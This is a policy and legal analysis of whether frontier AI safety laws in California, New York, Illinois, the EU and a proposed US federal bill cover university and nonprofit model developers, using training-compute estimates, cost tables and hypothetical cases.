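# Applying frontier AI safety obligations to universities and nonprofit developers

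## University and nonprofit AI developers and the duties at issue

Frontier AI laws place safety duties on the organisations that train the most computation-heavy general-purpose AI models. Legislators wrote these laws with a handful of large companies in mind, but universities, public research institutes and charities also train large language models. They usually have small teams, often share computers with other scientists, and mostly intend to publish the result. Whether the duties apply to them depends largely on how much computation they use to train their models.

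California passed a frontier AI safety law in September 2025, New York in December 2025, and Illinois on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, compares the three. All of them define a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training compute exceeds 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP). A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun training, such a model. A frontier developer counts as a large frontier developer, with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in gross revenue the year before.

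The European Union sets a lower threshold. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model, meaning one able to perform a wide range of tasks, poses "systemic risk" once its training compute passes 10^25 floating-point operations. A developer may rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, as the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* explains.

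None of these laws has a category for research bodies that matches ordinary usage, so this report uses its own definitions. An academic developer is a university or public research institute that trains its own models. A nonprofit developer is a charity, foundation or other non-university body that trains its own models and has no owners to pay.

### The duties

The duties fall into three categories. Risk assessment means working out whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, in part through red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the model behave harmfully to find its weaknesses. Security means protecting the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because whoever holds them can run and alter the model. Reporting covers published documents about each model, notices to the authorities when something goes wrong and, in Illinois, a yearly audit by an outside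 firm.

A frontier AI framework is a developer's written account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. A critical safety incident is an event that the developer must report, and its definition differs from law to law. In Crowell & Moring's summary, the Illinois definition includes unauthorised access to a model's weights and harm from a catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk there means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will kill or injure more than 50 people, do more than $1 billion in property damage, give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, act without meaningful human oversight or escape its developer's control.

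### Estimating training compute

Developers do not always publish their training compute, but anyone can estimate it from two numbers that they usually do publish:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's individual weights, and tokens are the word fragments or other small units of the training data. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes two, one multiplication and one addition, and working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

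Apertus is a model from the Swiss AI Initiative, which joins the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). The first version had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder's *Swiss AI Initiative introduces Apertus as a fully open language model*. At six operations per parameter per token, training took 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is 63% of the European threshold and about 6% of the American one. Version 1.5, released on July 24, 2026, continued the training of the 70-billion-parameter model for another 2 trillion tokens, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). This brought the total to about 17 trillion tokens and 7.1 × 10^24 operations.

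The table gives the same calculation for the other main academic and nonprofit developers, in descending order of estimated compute where an estimate is possible.

| Developer | Legal form | Model | Parameters | Training data | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Weights open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative | Two public universities and a national computing centre | Apertus 1.5 (July 2026) | 70 billion | 17 trillion tokens | 7.1 × 10^24 | Yes |
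| MBZUAI, Abu Dhabi | University | K2-V2 | 70 billion | 12 trillion tokens | 5.0 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Arc Institute | Nonprofit research institute | Evo 2 (2025) | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion nucleotides | 2.2 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Marin | Open lab led from Stanford University | Marin 32B (2025) | 32 billion | 6.4 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Ai2, Seattle | Nonprofit research institute | Olmo 3.1 (December 2025) | 32 billion | 5.9 trillion tokens | 1.1 × 10^24 | Yes |
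| Shanghai AI Laboratory | National research institute | Intern-S1-Pro (February 2026) | 1 trillion, 22 billion active | 6 trillion tokens, on top of an earlier model | 7.9 × 10^23, plus the earlier model's | Yes |
| EleutherAI | Nonprofit research institute | Comma v0.1 | 7 billion | 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10^22 | Yes |
| MBZUAI, Abu Dhabi | University | K2 Horizon (September 2026) | 375 billion, 23 billion active | Unconfirmed | Under 10^25 unless the data exceed 72 trillion tokens | Yes |

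All eight are open-weight models, meaning anyone can download the weights. The security duties are therefore an odd fit, since they are mainly meant to keep weights from getting out.

The word "active" in the table matters because the choice of parameter count can move a model across a legal threshold. Intern-S1-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, which consists largely of parallel sub-networks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The Shanghai government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026) reports 512 experts, of which the model uses eight at a time, or about 22 billion parameters. Putting the full trillion parameters into the formula would give 3.6 × 10^25 operations, more than three times the European threshold. The number of operations the chips actually perform depends on the active parameters and is about a forty-fifth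 of that.

*Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) describes how the team enlarged an earlier model, Intern-S1, by multiplying its experts, and then trained the result on 6 trillion more tokens. The table's figure for Intern-S1-Pro excludes any compute used to train the earlier model. At 22 billion active parameters, the total would still have to reach some 76 trillion tokens to meet 10^25 FLOP. The legal regimes differ on whether this inherited compute counts.

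The formula does not count reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good answers. That stage was modest for Olmo 3.1. Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) reports an extra 21 days on 224 chips, which adds about 8% to the chip time of the original model. The formula would miss more for companies that use reinforcement learning heavily. It also does not count the computing used by other models to prepare the data. The Shanghai team, for example, used existing models to write about 270 billion tokens of captions for scientific images.

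Some developers have newer models than the most heavily trained ones in the table. Marin finished a mixture-of-experts model in May 2026 with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, on a budget of only 10^23 operations, according to *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026). Marin published a forecast of the model's final training error before the run, and the actual error was lower. In August, Shanghai AI Laboratory followed Intern-S1-Pro with a 397-billion-parameter model, described in *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026). Even if every parameter were active for every token, the model's own training would need 42 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. The European threshold is one-tenth as high, and whether the model reaches it depends on the active parameters, the token count and the treatment of any inherited compute.

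Ai2's plans also point towards larger models. It announced no larger Olmo model between August and November 2026, but in October it released software for training large mixture-of-experts models. EleutherAI has moved away from larger models. In early 2022 it trained what was for a time the world's largest open-source language model, but it now describes its focus as broader than training.

No academic or nonprofit developer discussed here has trained a model past 10^26 FLOP, and none is known to have passed the European threshold of 10^25. On the available figures, Apertus is the closest, by a small margin. A 70-billion-parameter model reaches 10^25 at about 24 trillion tokens, 7 trillion more than Apertus has been trained on. A 100-billion-parameter model would reach it with the 17 trillion tokens already used for Apertus. Liip's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*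 reports that the official roadmap schedules Apertus 2.0 for 2027. Whether its developer becomes the first academic one to face the European threshold that year will depend on the model's size.

### Chips, days and money

An operation count means little to a dean or a grant officer until it is converted into a cost, which requires an assumption about how fast a chip works in practice. A reasonable round estimate for NVIDIA's H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, is 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, around 40% of its rated peak at the usual precision. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take 2.5 × 10^11 seconds of chip time, or about 69 million chip-hours. Ten thousand chips would need about 290 days.

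A summary of Ai2's *Olmo 3* project reports a run of about 56 days on 1,024 H100s at an estimated cost of $2.75 million, or almost exactly $2 per chip-hour. At that rate, a 10^26-FLOP run would cost about $139 million.

The B300, a newer NVIDIA chip, roughly halves the training time. The American company Arcee trained a large model on B300s in 33 days. One of its staff told VentureBeat, in *Arcee's U.S.-made open source Trinity Large and 10T checkpoint offer rare look*, that the previous generation would probably have taken two to three months. The cost depends on the B300's rental rate. At $4, twice the H100's rate, training costs the same on either chip, and the buyer only saves time. The last row below uses $4 as an illustration; at $6 the total would be $208 million.

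| Run | Chip | Chip-hours | Days on 10,000 chips | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5, all training to date | H100 | 5 million | 21 | $10 million at $2 |
| 10^25 (European threshold) | H100 | 7 million | 29 | $14 million at $2 |
| 10^26 (American threshold) | H100 | 69 million | 290 | $139 million at $2 |
| 10^26 (American threshold) | B300 | 35 million | 145 | $139 million at $4 |

These numbers are optimistic for a research lab. Ai2 spent about 47 of its 56 days on pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from raw text. The *Olmo 3 Technical Report Summary* reports that this stage used 5.9 trillion tokens. These figures imply about 2.7 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, a third below the round figure above. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would take 102 million chip-hours and cost about $204 million.

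Few academic developers can devote 10,000 chips to one job. The first Apertus used up to 4,096 chips on the Swiss supercomputer Alps. Performing 10^26 operations would take nearly two years on that many H100s running continuously, and almost eight years on Ai2's 1,024.

The final run is only part of the spending. Developers first do a long series of trial runs to settle the data mixture, the architecture and the settings. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that this exploratory work makes up 82% of a training effort in some cases. If that share held for a frontier model, the $139 million run would be part of a programme costing more than $750 million.

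### The gap between academic and company training

In February 2025, xAI's Grok 3 became the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Apertus 1.5, released seventeen months later, used about a fourteenth of that threshold. The leading company training run is therefore at least fourteen times larger than the leading academic one, and probably much more, since Grok 3 shows only what companies had reached by early 2025. The research group Epoch AI, in projections cited by the Center for Data Innovation, expects roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

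Apertus 1.5's training compute is about half a doubling short of the European threshold and nearly four doublings short of the American one. The difference between these two shortfalls matters more for the law than the overall gap does. An academic developer could reach the European threshold with a moderately larger grant or a new generation of chips, but reaching the American one would take far more money.

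Ai2 is a useful test because it is among the best-funded nonprofit developers. It won $152 million from the US National Science Foundation and NVIDIA in 2025 for open AI infrastructure, and its new cluster of B300s began operating in May 2026. If the whole sum went on chip time at the H100 rate, with 82% of it used for experiments, the remaining $27 million would pay for a final run of about 2 × 10^25 operations, which is double the European threshold and a fifth of the American one. This assumption is unrealistic because the award also has to support several partner universities and many smaller projects.

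University and nonprofit developers can be short of people as well as chips. In *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025), the Marin team recalls that on most days one person kept the 32-billion-parameter training run going, whereas releases of large models typically list hundreds of authors. An incident notice due within 72 hours, as in Illinois, might therefore fall to the same person who is managing the run.

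Academic developers mostly do not claim to be competing with the companies. Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich, a leader of Apertus, said in CSCS's (2026) announcement that the project "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, a researcher who left Ai2 called the Olmo models "far from the frontier in performance", even compared with models of the same size.

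MBZUAI is the exception, because it presents its K2 Horizon model as a direct competitor to the leading open-weight models (MBZUAI, 2026). The university's Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) has offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris. In the institute's own comparison, published in IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, the model scored 70.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of working through a computer's command line, against 80.5% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 80.9% for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna. On CritPt, a test of research-level physics, it scored 8.6%, against 16.9% for Sonnet 5 and 21.0% for GPT 5.6 Luna. So a university can now come within about ten points of a commercial model on some practical work, but remains well behind on the hardest reasoning.

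### Why compute is an imperfect sign of danger

Those K2 Horizon scores are also evidence against using training compute as the legal test. MBZUAI's earlier flagship, K2-V2, was a dense model, meaning that all 70 billion of its parameters are used for every token. *K2* reports that its training budget was roughly 12 trillion tokens. K2 Horizon has 23 billion active parameters, so it needs about a third as many operations per token. If the university trained both models on the same amount of data, the newer one would have used about a third of the compute, and a regulator who counted operations would consider it less of a concern. In IFM's comparison, K2 Horizon also beats NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra on most of the tests, despite having fewer than half as many active parameters.

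Developers can also build a capable model without the compute needed to train one from scratch, by starting from a model that is already capable. They can distil a large model, which means training a small one to imitate it, or continue training somebody else's. InternLM's *Intern-S2-Preview* describes a 35-billion-parameter science model from Shanghai that continues the training of Qwen3.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its developers report that it performs comparably to the trillion-parameter Intern-S1-Pro on several core scientific tasks. This route suits university budgets particularly well, and a lab that took it could end up with a much stronger model than its own compute use would suggest.

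The Center for Data Innovation points out that a threshold on training compute misses much of the computing reasoning models do, because they do it after training, when they answer questions.

A model's risks can also depend on its subject matter. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, was trained on DNA sequences instead of ordinary text and can generate new ones. Its training took 2.2 × 10^24 operations, far below both thresholds. Its developers still saw a hazard and, according to NVIDIA, excluded from the training data viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants. Adding those viruses back would barely change the operation count but could change what the model can do.

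The Center for Data Innovation concludes from problems like these that the current definitions have no strong technical basis. It wants Congress to direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. It also argues that a fixed compute threshold will cover harmless models as training gets cheaper and miss dangerous ones that took little compute. Both points seem right, and the second applies more to academic developers at present, since none of their models is anywhere near 10^26 operations.

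But a capability test would be harder for a university to apply than a compute test. A professor who knows the planned parameter count and dataset size can work out in a minute, before applying for computer time, whether a run will cross a compute threshold. Under a capability test, the lab would have to train the model and evaluate it for dangerous abilities before it knew whether the law applied, and that evaluation is itself one of the law's expensive duties.

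## When US frontier AI laws cover a university or nonprofit

Three US states, California, New York and Illinois, have frontier AI laws, and the conditions for being covered are nearly identical in each. An organization is covered only if it is a "person" in the legal sense, has used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and is not exempt. Whether it has a few basic duties or the full set then depends on its revenue. The conditions are so similar because the states used one template, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The remaining differences in wording rarely affect companies, but several affect universities.

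Only California's law is in force. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) sets no effective date, so it took effect on January 1, 2026, under the state's default rule. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, in heavily amended form. The amending bill, S.8828, which reached the New York State Senate (2026) in January, replaced the original text with one much closer to California's. Illinois's SB 315, enacted as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but gives large developers another year before they must publish a frontier AI framework and hire an outside auditor.

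### Which bodies count as a "person"

All three laws define a frontier developer as a "person" who trains a frontier model. New York defines "person" to include individuals, firms, corporations, associations, committees and "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". Illinois uses almost the same list. Private universities, charities and foundations fit because nearly all of them are corporations, trusts or associations, and the definition does not depend on profit.

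The list probably does not cover state universities. The word "other" implies that everything earlier in the list is also nongovernmental, and a state university is a public body. Legislators who meant to include public bodies would have had no reason to write "nongovernmental," although many state universities, including the University of Illinois, are legally corporations, and "corporation" appears in the list without qualification. On this reading, the University of Illinois could train a model past the threshold without having to file any reports on it with the state, while Northwestern University, a private university in Illinois, would have to file all of them.

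In practice, it can be unclear whether a model was trained by a government body, because some state universities hold grants through separately incorporated foundations, which may well be nongovernmental organisations. If such a foundation employs the researchers and pays for the computer time, a regulator could fairly treat it as the body that trained the model.

SB 53 does not define "person", so whether it covers a state university depends on how California courts read the word. They presume that general words in a statute do not include government agencies. The state's Supreme Court relied on that presumption in *Wells v. One2One Learning Foundation* (2006), when it held that public school districts were not "persons" who could be sued under California's False Claims Act. But the presumption is weaker where a law would not interfere with an agency's sovereign powers, and a duty to publish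 a report about a model would hardly interfere with them. The University of California could also argue that it is exempt because the state constitution gives it unusual independence. State universities in California can therefore argue that SB 53 does not cover them, but their argument is less secure than that of state universities in New York and Illinois.

### What counts towards 10^26 operations

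The threshold applies only to foundation models, which all three states define as models that are trained on a broad data set, produce general outputs and can be used for a wide range of tasks. A specialised scientific model might therefore fall outside the laws, whatever its size. For example, the Arc Institute could argue that the DNA sequences used to train Evo 2 are not a broad data set.

A university or nonprofit can become a frontier developer before it finishes a training run. In California and New York, it qualifies once it has begun training a model with the intention of using more than 10^26 operations. A university whose grant ran out a tenth of the way through would probably still count, though it could argue that it has no frontier model because the definition requires that the model "was trained" with that much compute. Illinois's definition does not mention intention, so it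 is less clear whether an unfinished run counts there. This has limited practical effect because most of the basic duties arise only on release or after an accident. The main exception is the whistleblower rules in California and Illinois, which bind a frontier developer from the start.

The total includes the original training run and later modifications, but the definition does not mention earlier trial runs. This omission favours research labs. If experiments took up 82% of the effort, as Ai2 estimates they sometimes do, a lab would use more than four times as much compute on them as on the final run without moving closer to the legal threshold.

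Training compute adds up across successive versions of one model. For Apertus 1.5, all 7.1 × 10^24 operations count toward the threshold, not just the 8.4 × 10^23 that the new version added.

### Adapting a model that someone else trained

Almost any university could download an open-weight frontier model and adapt it. All three states' definitions count the compute for the original training run and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning ..." that the developer applies to an earlier model. The largest uncertainty in these laws for universities is whether an academic lab has to include a company's original training run in its own total.

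Suppose a company releases the weights of a model that took 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train, and a university lab fine-tunes it with another 10^22. At the rates used earlier for H100 chips, the lab's work takes about 6,900 chip-hours and costs about $14,000. The adapted model took a total of 1.5001 × 10^26 operations to train, so it looks like a frontier model, although the lab's share is one ten-thousandth of the threshold.

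In California and New York, the lab is probably not a frontier developer. Both states' definitions also require that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold, and this lab has used only 10^22 operations. A regulator could argue that the threshold includes the original run, whoever carried it out, but that argument is strained because it treats the university as having used computers that the company ran before the university was involved.

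Illinois's definition is shorter than New York's and leaves more room for doubt. It covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", without mentioning the computing power that person has used. The most natural reading is still that the person's own training must use that much computing power.

The clause makes most sense as a rule against splitting up a run. Without it, a company could use 9 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, then claim that neither stage crossed the threshold. The wider purpose of SB 53 also favours the narrow reading. The California Legislature said in its findings that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also told the state's Department of Technology to consider, when recommending changes to the definitions, whether people can work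 out before training if the law will apply to them. A lab that adapts a downloaded model often cannot work this out if the total includes the original run, because developers do not always publish their training compute.

There is a safety argument for counting the original training run, because fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, so a cheap modification may create a risk that the original developer had controlled. SB 53 is also meant to be interpreted liberally in line with its purposes. But if the original run counts, every student who fine-tunes an open-weight frontier model becomes a frontier developer, and if the student attends a rich private university, the university's revenue counts too. The university would then have to write a frontier AI framework, and in Illinois pay for a yearly audit, because of $14,000 of computing. It is hard to believe any of the three legislatures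 intended this. An amendment limiting the count to compute the developer itself used would remove the doubt. California has an early opportunity to make this change, since its Department of Technology must send its first recommendations by January 1, 2027.

A lab that distils a large model into a small one is not modifying the large model, so the definitions give no basis for counting the large model's training compute toward the small model's total.

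### Revenue and the large-developer tier

The $500 million revenue test for large developers counts affiliates' revenue and revenue unrelated to AI. A private university with 10,000 students who each pay $50,000 takes in $500 million from tuition alone, so any other revenue would put it over the threshold. Stanford University, which leads the Marin project, takes in several billion dollars a year. If Marin trained a frontier model and Stanford counted as its developer, Stanford would be a large frontier developer even if the project employed only a few people.

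A nonprofit that only trains frontier models might stay below the revenue threshold. Even if Ai2 received its entire $152 million award in one year, and all of it counted as revenue, the total would be less than a third of the threshold. A charity that raised the estimated $750 million for a complete frontier training programme evenly over two years would have $375 million in revenue each year, so it would not become a large developer.

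None of the three laws defines gross revenue. Tuition and hospital fees clearly count, but it is unclear whether restricted gifts and investment returns do. One exceptional donation could also make a charity count as large for a single year. A developer's revenue includes that of its affiliates, which are organizations that control the developer, that it controls, or that share a controller with it. A foundation that only gives grants to a lab is not an affiliate, but one that appoints most of the lab's board probably is.

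The test is a poor measure of what an academic lab can spend, because the lab has no claim on the university's tuition or hospital income. It is a better measure of administrative capacity, because a rich university already employs lawyers, security staff and compliance officers, whereas a small charity might have to hire all of them. Asking more of the university therefore makes some sense, but the threshold would be easier to defend if it also depended on how much the institution spends on AI.

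Large developers must publish a frontier AI framework and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models. New York and Illinois also make them file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs. Only Illinois requires an annual independent audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as a significant step beyond the other states' laws.

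The state attorneys general can seek civil penalties only from large developers. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California. In New York and Illinois it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both states also charge $1,000 a day for failing to file the disclosure statement. That charge is worded to cover "any person" who develops a "large frontier model", a term neither law defines, but only large developers have to file.

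A smaller frontier developer therefore has legal duties but faces no fines for breaching them. It must publish a basic report when it releases a model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In California, employees whose job is to manage the risk of safety incidents can sue any frontier developer that punishes them for raising concerns, and the court can order the developer to pay their legal fees. Many academic labs have nobody with that job, so their staff would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Illinois has similar protections for staff, but New York's amended act has none.

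### New York's exemption for academic research

Of the three states, only New York exempts universities. Its State Senate bill excludes accredited colleges and universities "in New York state" to the extent that they are "engaging in academic research regarding artificial intelligence models". It also excludes the Empire AI consortium (a state-backed partnership that runs shared computers for New York research institutions) and a related institute.

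The exemption depends on both the institution and the activity. Columbia University could train a frontier model to study how such models learn, and publish the results, without any duty under the act. If Columbia sold access to the same model, it would have trouble calling the sales academic research. The phrase "to the extent" suggests that it would lose the exemption for the sales but keep it for the research. The act does not define academic research. Publishing weights so that other scientists can check a result seems to qualify, but offering a free chatbot to the general public is more doubtful.

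Universities outside New York get no such exemption, although the state's law can apply to them. It covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and once a university publishes a model's weights, people there can download and run them. If Stanford and Columbia released identical open-weight frontier models for the same scientific purpose, only Stanford would have to report to New York. The words "in New York state" also leave unclear whether a university with its main campus elsewhere qualifies for the exemption if it has a branch in Manhattan.

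No state exempts nonprofits as such. In New York, a charity that trains models purely for research has to comply, even though a university doing the same work does not, because the charity is not an accredited college. Using Empire AI's computers would not clearly exempt the charity, since the exemption covers the consortium and does not mention its users. California has no comparable exemption, even for CalCompute, its planned public computing cluster, which the legislature wants to place within the University of California if possible.

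Illinois has no research exemption, but its definition of deployment excludes some sharing for research. A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is "researching, developing, or evaluating" it. California and New York exclude only development and evaluation. Because Illinois adds "researching," an Illinois university can share a frontier model with another university's scientists for research without first publishing a report. The exclusion probably does not cover an open-weight release, because anyone can download the weights for any purpose.

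### The federal bill

A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would change several of these results. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on July 23, 2026, with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act.

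The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but replaces the revenue test with one that combines revenue and AI development spending. A developer qualifies as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. A higher tier, for very large developers, requires more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending.

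For universities, only the spending half of the test would make a difference. Any research university exceeds $50 million in revenue over three years, or about $17 million a year, but few would spend $1 billion on AI in that time. The estimated $750 million programme falls short of that, so the private university that counts as large under the state laws would not be large under the bill. Free time on a public supercomputer might not count, because the bill measures amounts "paid or incurred". Money spent on security and evaluation does count, so a lab that spent more on precautions would move closer to the large tier.

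The federal bill would be harsher on smaller developers than the state laws are. Any frontier developer that broke the bill's reporting rules could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day a new violation. A grant-funded charity that missed the 72-hour deadline for an incident report would risk no fine in any of the three states but could owe up to $1 million a day under the federal bill. The bill has no exemption for research or nonprofits. It covers any "entity" operating in interstate or foreign commerce and does not define "entity", which makes it harder for a state university to argue that the bill does not cover it.

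The bill's fine-tuning clause has the same ambiguity as Illinois's. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Unless the order said otherwise, it would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. The order would bind the original developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew of the order and acted in concert with them. An independent university lab could apparently keep developing and using its own fine-tuned copy, but a lab working with the developer might not be able to.

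The federal bill would preempt most of the state rules. States could not adopt or enforce requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The word "new" may exclude existing laws, but the ban on enforcement suggests the drafters meant to cover them. California's whistleblower protections might survive because they fall outside those subjects. New York's universities would lose the practical benefit of their exemption from state law, because the federal law replacing it would not exempt them.

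An earlier draft from Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan would have preempted state laws for only three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The preemption clause in the July bill has no end date.

Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act, and the state laws stand. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that in late August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a committee to amend and vote on the bill in September, and wanted to add rules on keeping models contained. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor as of September 17. If the current Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before it ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and supporters would have to reintroduce it in the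 new Congress.

### Four cases

The table applies these rules to four bodies outside New York. In each hypothetical case, the body trains a general-purpose model from scratch with 1.2 × 10^26 operations after January 1, 2027, publishes the weights, and spends less than $1 billion on AI over three years. The final column shows what would happen if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in its July 2026 form.

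| Developer | California | New York | Illinois | FRONTIER Act bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private university with $3 billion in annual revenue | Large frontier developer | Large frontier developer, with no exemption | Large frontier developer | Frontier developer below the large tier; fines possible |
| State university with $3 billion in annual revenue | Unsettled; large if it is a "person" | Probably outside the law | Probably outside the law | Probably a frontier developer below the large tier; fines possible |
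| Nonprofit lab with $150 million a year in grants | Frontier developer; no civil penalties | Frontier developer; no civil penalties | Frontier developer; no civil penalties | Frontier developer below the large tier; fines possible |
| Four private universities, each with $1 billion in annual revenue and a quarter of the compute | Unsettled | Probably a large frontier developer as a group | Probably a large frontier developer as a group | Unsettled |

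The joint project is the hardest case because each university contributes only 3 × 10^25 operations, less than a third of the threshold. The New York and Illinois laws count a "group of persons acting in concert" as a person, so the four universities together can be a frontier developer even though none of them would be one alone. Their revenue would exceed $500 million either way, since they have $4 billion combined and each has more than $500 million. SB 53 has no such phrase, so a California regulator would have to argue that the project is an association with its own legal identity, or that each university used all the compute.

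The partners could change the answer by setting up a joint charity to train the model. The charity would then be the developer in all three states. If the four universities had equal votes on its board, none would control it, and their revenue would probably not count towards the $500 million. A charity with a budget of $200 million a year would then be an ordinary frontier developer, and the framework, the Illinois audit and the risk of civil penalties would not apply to it, even though the same researchers were training the same model. If one university appointed most of the board, the charity would become its affiliate and would count as a large developer.

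A New York university that joined such a project could claim the academic exemption for its own research, but the exemption would not cover its partners. Neither the New York law nor the Illinois law addresses whether a state university partner's compute counts towards a group's total when the university itself is probably not a "person" under the law. The partners would be wise to agree before training begins on which of them is the developer and which will file any reports.

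## When European and Chinese rules cover a research model

Coverage under the EU AI Act depends mainly on what the developer does with the finished model, whereas coverage under the American laws depends on compute and revenue. A university that trains a large model and keeps it in the lab usually has no duties under the EU Act, while one that posts a much smaller model online may have several.

State universities have a weaker argument that they fall outside the European law than they do in New York or Illinois. The Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities and agencies, as well as people and companies, if they build or commission a model and put it on the market under their own name. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, shows that the Act still applies to providers outside the EU after this year's amendments. Stanford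 and ETH Zurich are therefore potential providers, just as universities in the EU are.

Duties for general-purpose models under the EU AI Act began on August 2, 2025. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later, and models that were on the market before the duties began have until August 2, 2027 to comply, as EUbusiness reports. Article 101 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amends the Act, took effect on July 27, 2026. It mainly gives organisations more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk AI systems, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that it does not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models.

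### The two research provisions

Article 2(6) excludes a model from the Act altogether if the developer built it and put it into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Putting a model into service means supplying it for first use, either to the body that will run it or for the developer's own use. A physics department that builds a model only to study turbulence could rely on the exclusion for as long as it uses the model that way.

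Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development work on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The purpose of the work is irrelevant, so a company preparing a product benefits as much as a university does. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions.

Article 3(63) of the AI Act excludes models from the definition of "general-purpose AI model" while their developers use them for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Recital 109, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says that people who develop or use models for scientific research need not comply. But Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that a recital cannot override an article. In *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, Wernick and Meding (2025) think it uncertain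 whether Articles 2(6) and 2(8) apply to general-purpose models, because both articles mention only "AI models" and the Act seems to give general-purpose models their own exceptions.

The Act does not define scientific research but distinguishes it from "product-oriented" research. Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looks for a definition in the EU's chemicals law, which makes a similar distinction. That law defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, and product research as work to develop or scale up a product. By analogy, studying how a model computes its answers or deliberately training a model with a fault in order to examine it would be scientific research. Finding ways to use chips more efficiently would be product-oriented.

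That analogy would be a problem for universities, because much academic work on language models, including Marin's, is about how to train them better. Pistillo accepts that the analogy has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is undoubtedly scientific despite its size, and the EU's data protection law treats technological development and privately funded research as scientific. The broader reading seems more sensible for a university lab that publishes a training method and has nothing to sell, because a narrow reading would make the lab's status depend on what companies later did with its results.

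### Private training and internal use

Suppose a European university trains a general-purpose language model with 5 × 10^24 operations, about as many as K2-V2 took. The exemption in Article 2(8) applies while the university trains and tests the model in private, whatever it plans to do with the model later. Pistillo thinks the exemption might cover only some of the planning, pretraining and later refinement, but the phrase "any research, testing or development activity" in the article suggests that it covers all of them.

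Pistillo argues that a developer who builds a model into a system and lets its own staff use it has put that system into service. Article 2(8) then no longer applies, and Recital 97 treats the model inside the system as placed on the market. Article 2(6) can apply instead if the only users are linguists studying how the model handles grammar, but neither provision applies if the admissions office uses it to rank applicants.

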